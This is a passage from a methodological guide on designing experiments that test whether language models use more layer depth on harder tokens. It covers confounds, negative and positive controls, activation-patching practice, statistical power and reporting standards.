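The studies described so far disagree partly because many of them changed several things along with difficulty, or measured one kind of computation and drew conclusions about another. A sound experiment takes six steps. Researchers should make as many choices as possible before they see results that could influence those choices.

1. State which measure of computation, which notion of difficulty and which strength of claim is at issue.
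2. Fix the difficulty of each problem without using the model under test.
3. Vary difficulty while holding everything else constant.
4. Run negative controls, where the method should find nothing, and a positive control, where it should find a known effect.
5. Check the result with a measure that works differently.
6. Report enough for someone else to show that the claim is false.

### Stating the claim and fixing the difficulty

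"Harder tokens get more computation" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how to measure computation or difficulty. If settling depth doesn't rise with the number of hops, causal depth still might, or settling depth might rise with surprisal instead. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and urge researchers to turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that evidence could contradict. For the family stories, such a hypothesis might be that in Llama 3.1 8B, the settling depth at the answer token is at least two layers greater for six-hop stories than for two-hop stories of the same length. The hypothesis should also include the lens and threshold used to measure settling depth.

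*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a mismatch between the measurement and the claim as one of four ways interpretability research goes wrong. For example, a researcher decodes a concept from a network's states and reports that the network computes it. Calling late settling "effort" is a similar mistake. The stronger claim that extra computation improves predictions also needs the controls with matched and shuffled depths, which a claim about correlation doesn't.

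Difficulty labels should come from how the researcher built the problem, such as its number of hops, or from an outside source such as a parser or human error rates. If they come from the model's own loss or settling depth, they may correlate with computation only because of how difficulty was defined. The model's accuracy can still be used to check the labels, since it should be lower on problems labeled harder.

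### When the mix of words changes

Suppose that function words such as "the" and "of" settle at layer 12 and content words at layer 24 in every text. Easy texts contain more function words than hard ones.

| | Function words settle at | Content words settle at | Share of function words | Mean settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy texts | 12 | 24 | 70% | 15.6 |
| Hard texts | 12 | 24 | 40% | 19.2 |

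The mean is 3.6 layers greater for hard texts, yet no token of either type settles later in them. The whole difference comes from the mix of words. To separate the two, let π(τ) be the share of tokens of type τ and D(τ) their mean settling depth. The difference between the means is then

Σ π_hard(τ) [D_hard(τ) − D_easy(τ)] + Σ [π_hard(τ) − π_easy(τ)] D_easy(τ).

The first sum compares tokens of the same type and is zero here. The second sum comes from the difference in the mix of token types and is −0.3 × 12 + 0.3 × 24 = 3.6.

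The mix of function and content words can also hide a real effect. Suppose function words settle at layer 12 in both easy and hard texts, while content words settle at layer 24 in the easy texts and layer 26 in the hard ones. If function words make up 40 percent of the easy texts and 50 percent of the hard texts, the mean settling layer falls slightly, from 19.2 to 19.0, even though content words settle two layers later.

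Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, found this problem in real models. They weakened either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each layer's output a fifth of the way towards its average. They then measured how much accuracy fell on school mathematics solutions and on Wikipedia articles. Their interaction score is

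(early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia).

A positive score suggests that mathematics depends especially on the early layers. The table gives the score in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.5 | +52 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.3 | +82 | −3.3 |
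| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +72 | −1.3 |

Whitespace made up 8 to 10 percent of the tokens to be predicted in the mathematics text and less than 3 percent in Wikipedia. Weakening the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91 percent of positions in the mathematics text, so they got far more of the spaces right. This counted as negative damage from weakening the late layers, which made the early layers look more important.

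The positive score appeared in all five models the researchers audited, so replicating a result across models doesn't protect against this error when every model reads the same texts. The researchers scored each prediction against the token three places ahead rather than the next one, so the size of the whitespace effect may not carry over to ordinary next-token experiments. But any average over a whole text could go wrong in the same way.

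One remedy is to report results for each type of token. Another is to recompute the average with the same mix of types for both sets of texts, but this can be less decisive. When Li and colleagues gave both sets the Wikipedia mix, the score became negative for Qwen and Llama but stayed positive for Gemma, because even a small share of whitespace tokens outweighed all the others. Researchers should also choose the types before they look at the results. When Li and colleagues deliberately put every token that begins with a space into the whitespace class, the whitespace effect shrank by a factor of more than eight.

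### Other differences between easy and hard problems

Harder problems are often longer, and length alone can raise a depth measure, for example when the measure takes the largest effect over all positions. An experimenter could make every family story ten sentences long, with two to ten sentences linking the two people in the question and the rest about other relatives. The model then also has to find the relevant sentences, which makes the short chains harder than their hop count suggests. A second version could replace the sentences about other relatives with remarks about the weather, which are easier to ignore. If depth rises with the number of hops in both versions, neither length nor search is a likely explanation. The prompt also shouldn't include a token that gives the length, which the original MANO problems contain.

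Later tokens have more context to draw on, so if the hard tokens in an experiment tend to come late in the text, an effect of position will look like an effect of difficulty. Li and colleagues controlled for position by splitting each text into quarters and comparing whitespace tokens within each quarter, and by reweighting the mathematics so that its whitespace had the same distribution of positions as in Wikipedia. The whitespace effect stayed positive under both checks.

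A model's prediction can settle early when the answer is a common word, because common words are its default guess, so a researcher may mistake a difference in word frequency for one in difficulty. The cleanest way to avoid this is to compare predictions of the same word. With family stories, for example, a researcher can compare two-hop and ten-hop stories whose answer is "daughter". This requires many more than 100 stories per level, because 100 stories spread over fourteen possible answers leave only about seven for each.

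The format of the answer can lead an experimenter to measure the wrong token. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat the space before a number as a separate token. An experimenter who reads the model's state after "The answer is" would then be studying how the model predicts a space. If the hard problems have longer answers, the later tokens in those answers may be easy to predict and lower the average depth. Curth and colleagues avoided this by using one-token answers, leaving out in-law relations because most models write them as several tokens. Checking the model's output also helps, since the model may be predicting a line break instead of the answer.

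Models are usually less confident on hard problems, and many depth measures change with confidence. For example, the recovery score for activation patching is the shift in the answer's score divided by the gap between the original and changed runs. Suppose a patch that does nothing useful shifts the answer's score by 0.3, up in half of the stories and down in the other half. If the gap is 6 on easy stories, the recovery is 0.05 or −0.05. If the gap is 1 on hard stories, it is 0.3 or −0.3. Curth and colleagues set negative values to zero, which would make the averages 0.025 and 0.15. The information would seem to arrive earlier in the hard stories, although the patch did nothing useful in either. Keeping the negative values removes this bias, and comparing stories with similar gaps gives further protection.

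An intervention can also lower accuracy more where the model was more accurate to begin with. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of easy questions right and 20 percent of hard ones, and removing some layers destroys half of the correct answers in both groups. Accuracy falls by 40 points on the easy questions and 10 on the hard ones, so the easy questions seem to depend four times as much on those layers. Li and colleagues found such an effect when they scored ordinary next-token predictions of content words. The interaction score was between 0.9 and 1.5 points in five models, all of which predicted more of these words correctly in the mathematics than in Wikipedia. After the researchers gave both texts the same proportions of words that the intact model got right and wrong, the score lay between −0.3 and 0.3 and was indistinguishable from zero in every model.

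If a study keeps only the questions the model answered correctly, the hard ones that remain may be those the model had memorised or guessed. It is better to choose a range of difficulty over which the model does well, and to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

Memorised shortcuts make a nominally hard problem easy. Curth and colleagues used a generator that repeats family trees, so a model could learn who is related to whom by name. For their fine-tuning experiments, they renamed everyone to "Person1", "Person2" and so on, in random order, and tested the models on combinations of relations absent from the training set. Another check is to delete one necessary link from the problem. If the model still gives the right answer more often than chance, it did not need all the steps.

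Researchers can't hold all of this constant in ordinary text, so they have to adjust for it statistically. Riccio and Maturo's study of reading times is a good example. Their regression included the length and frequency of each word and the two before it, the word's position in the sentence, its number of tokens, its surprisal given only the previous word, and the model's final surprisal and entropy. It also included surprisal from the single layer that best predicted reading times, chosen using only the training texts. The depth measure had to improve predictions on new texts beyond all of these.

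### Controls that should find nothing

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions appeared to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its states predicted the review's label better than chance.

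An untrained network is useful as a negative control because it also has settling depths. Its readouts change from layer to layer, and the changes may depend on the length of the prompt or on which tokens it contains. Riccio and Maturo cite research in which a model's top-ranked tokens settled in a regular order even in untrained networks. If a researcher runs the whole analysis on B random networks and k of them give an effect at least as large as the trained model's, the probability of such a result by chance is about

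p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05 if none matches the trained model. Milder controls randomise only some layers, or use a model from partway through training.

The control should use the same method as the main experiment. Riccio and Maturo read their untrained networks with the logit lens, because the tuned lenses they used elsewhere exist only for trained models. Part of the difference between the trained and untrained networks could therefore come from the lens.

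Shuffling the difficulty labels tests whether an effect could be luck. The researcher randomly reassigns "easy" and "hard" among the problems and reruns the analysis, does this many times, and checks how often the shuffled labels give as large an effect as the real ones. Each rerun should include every choice the researcher made, such as which layer and threshold to use. Someone who tries 32 layers and four thresholds runs 128 tests, and about six of them would pass at the 5 percent level by luck. An ordinary shuffle doesn't detect confounds such as length, because it breaks the labels' link to length as well as to difficulty. Shuffling only among problems of equal length controls for length, and the same can be done for any other known difference.

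A negative control can also reveal an effect that a simple comparison would miss. When Riccio and Maturo added their depth measure to the regression, the two extra coefficients reduced accuracy on new texts somewhat, whether or not they carried information. The average gain across the eight collections was 0.07 thousandths of a nat per word, indistinguishable from zero. A control version of the measure, with the layers in random order, causes the same loss of accuracy. Compared with this control, the average gain from the real measure was 0.23 thousandths of a nat per word, and it was positive in seven of the eight collections.

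Many depth studies train a small component, often called a probe, to read a model's states. Examples are a tuned lens and a classifier that predicts the answer. The probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task. They assign each word a random part of speech that stays the same in all contexts, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

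On real parts of speech, a probe with a hidden layer was 97.3 percent accurate and a linear probe 97.2 percent. On the random labels, they were 92.8 and 71.2 percent accurate. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore only 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe. The control also changed the comparison between layers, which matters for any claim about depth. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The first layer may have scored well because words are easier to identify from it.

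*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build theirs. In their control task, "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, though in natural language it can be either. The best a model can do on such a task is memorise the words it has seen and guess the most common label for the rest. This objection limits what high selectivity proves about language, but it matters less for measuring how much a probe can memorise. In the family stories, a researcher could assign a random relation to each pair of names as a control and train the same probe to predict it at every layer. If the probe did almost as well on the random relations as on the real ones at layer 5, a correct answer at that layer would be weak evidence that the model had already worked out the relation.

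### A control that should find something

If a measure shows no difference between easy and hard problems, researchers need to check that it can detect one before they trust the result. They can do this by building a known difference into a looped model. They pick problems that the model solves after k iterations but not after k − 1, and freeze every token's state after the k-th. The remaining iterations then add nothing, so the researchers know how much depth the model used. Because each iteration works like a layer, they can treat the model as an ordinary transformer and apply the measure to it. A measure that gives the same depth for k = 2 and k = 10 can't support a claim that depth is constant.

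A more demanding version of the test keeps most tokens at the same depth and lets only 5% run deeper on the hard problems, which may be closer to how a written solution looks. A measure taken at those tokens would detect the extra depth, which an average over the whole answer may miss.

Models trained on the task are an easier positive control to obtain, although nobody knows how much depth they actually use. Curth and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that the size and direction of layer updates can respond when depth use changes a lot, and Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic networks show the same for residual erasure. Neither shows that the depth score responds, and the null results for MATH and MQuAKE depend on that score.

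### Checking with a second measure

A second measure is most useful when it has different weaknesses from the first. For example, an intervention is a better check on a lens than a second threshold on the same lens, which would share its errors. Interventions can also mislead, because a network may contain several routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which removing a component changed little because other parts compensated. A model may therefore normally use a layer on a hard problem even if skipping that layer has no effect.

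Two researchers using activation patching on the same model could locate a computation at different depths because they chose different settings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the settings matter. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL sentences to complete, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They removed the key information either by adding random noise to the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower" or by replacing them with a similar phrase, such as "The Colosseum". They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact there. With replacement, the peak nearly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how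 many layers were restored together.

Noise may produce such differences by giving the model inputs unlike any in its training. Zhang and Nanda examined attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Normally, 58 percent of the heads' attention went to Mary. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", 26 percent went to Mary and 21 percent to John, and restoring other parts of the network could not fully repair the pattern. When they replaced the word instead, the heads worked normally with the roles of the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, with words that have the same number of tokens. In a comparison of easy and hard problems, replacement also avoids the risk that noise disrupts one kind of prompt more than the other.

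They also recommend measuring the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, rather than the right answer's probability. In the experiment with names, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 after the replacement. A component that works against that answer could lower it by at most 0.03, so measuring probability failed to detect one such component. This limitation is worse on hard problems, because the right answer often has a low probability to begin with.

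Patching several layers together can exaggerate a peak. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. A peak from a five-layer window could also come from any of the five layers. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers.

The choice of which word to change also affects what a test finds. When the researchers changed the second "John", most of their methods missed the heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence. Almost all the methods found these heads when the researchers changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Different changes trace different information, so a researcher testing a chain of relations should change each link in turn.

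Researchers should also patch in both directions, from the original run to the changed one and back. In the fine-tuned models of Curth and colleagues, restoring "brother" in a story that had been changed to "uncle" worked much less well than patching "uncle" into the original story. The models had already passed information about "uncle" to later tokens, but little about "brother". The two experiments therefore give different estimates of how early the model uses a relation.

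### What a null result needs

An experiment that finds no effect is informative only if it had a high probability of detecting a real effect large enough to matter. This probability is the experiment's power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that low-powered experiments are common in natural language processing research, and warns that their significant results are more likely to exaggerate an effect or get its direction wrong.

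Researchers can calculate the sample they need in advance. According to *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for such tests, the inputs are the expected difference, its standard deviation, the power and the significance level. To compare the mean depth of two separate groups of problems at a 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

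problems, where δ is the smallest difference that matters and σ is the standard deviation of depth among problems of the same difficulty. Suppose σ is 6 layers and a difference of 2 layers would matter. Each group then needs about 142 problems. The table turns the calculation around, still with σ = 6, to give the smallest difference that a given number of problems would detect 80 percent of the time.

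| Problems per level | Smallest detectable difference | Where that number appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 layers | Csordás and colleagues, for each level of MATH and each number of hops |
| 30 | 4.3 layers | Curth and colleagues, patching |
| 100 | 2.4 layers | Curth and colleagues, logit lens |
| 142 | 2.0 layers | |
| 565 | 1.0 layer | |

These figures are only a guide to the published studies, because σ is an assumption and the depth score isn't a simple average over problems. Still, with 20 problems per level and a true difference of 2 layers, the test would detect the difference only about 18 percent of the time. Only an observed difference of at least 3.7 layers would be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true difference by at least 85 percent. Csordás and colleagues computed many of their other results on only ten examples from GSM8K.

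Pairing the stories reduces the number the test needs. The researcher writes an easy and a hard version of each story, with the same names and the same answer. If the depths of the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference is 6 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 3.8 layers, and the required sample falls from 142 stories in each group to about 29 pairs.

Averaging over long answers can hide a real effect. Suppose a hard problem adds two layers at five tokens of a 100-token answer, which raises the answer's average by 0.1 layers. Even if the averages have a standard deviation of only one layer across problems, detecting this takes about 1,570 problems per difficulty level. Extra tokens from the same texts add less information than the same number of independent tokens, because tokens within a text resemble each other. Riccio and Maturo analysed 81,957 words but treated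 the 1,354 passages and sentences they came from as the independent observations.

A null result should be reported with a confidence interval, because a lack of significance doesn't show whether a large difference is still possible. Suppose the measured difference is 0.3 layers, which is not significant with either 20 or 430 problems per level. With 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about −3.4 to 4.0, so a difference of two layers is possible. With 430, it runs from −0.5 to 1.1, which is good evidence against a difference that large.

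The measure of computation needs room to rise, however large the sample. Riccio and Maturo considered defining a word's depth as the point by which 90 percent of the change in its surprisal had happened. In their ten models, this point fell in the top fifth of the network for 60 to 89 percent of words, so most words would have had nearly the same depth. They instead used the average position of the change, which had a median between 38 and 50 percent of the way through the network.

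### Reporting enough to be refuted

Readers can check a claim about difficulty only if they can regroup its results. Li and colleagues recommend recording each score with the token to be predicted, so that anyone can later compute the effect for each type of token. A paper should also report the lens, the threshold, the exit rule, the problems it excluded and every measure it tried, including those that showed no effect. Correlations should use individual answers, since a correlation over five group averages hides most of the variation.

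Small differences in loss can come from the hardware. Wu and colleagues evaluated the same weights on two types of graphics processor, and the loss differed by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. That is more than half of the 0.0083 by which their smallest model's loss rose when they shuffled its chosen depths among the tokens. They avoided the problem by running the models they compared in the same session.

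The conclusion should cover only what the experiment varied. A comparison of three benchmarks, like that of Hu, Zhou and Zhang, gives little evidence about how computation varies between harder and easier problems of the same kind.

### A checklist for readers

- Did the researchers measure layers run, sufficient depth, settling depth or causal depth, and is their conclusion about the same quantity?
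- Could they have labelled each problem easy or hard without running the model?
- Do the easy and hard problems have the same length, wording and answer format?
- Does the effect appear within each type of token, or only in the average?
- Does it remain among predictions of similar confidence, and for both right and wrong answers?
- Could the model have memorised the answers or found a shortcut?
- Does the method find nothing in an untrained network, or when the difficulty labels are shuffled among problems of equal length?
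- Has the same measure detected a difference in depth that was known to exist?
- If the researchers found no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?
- If they claim that extra computation helped, did their model beat one that ran every token to the same average depth?
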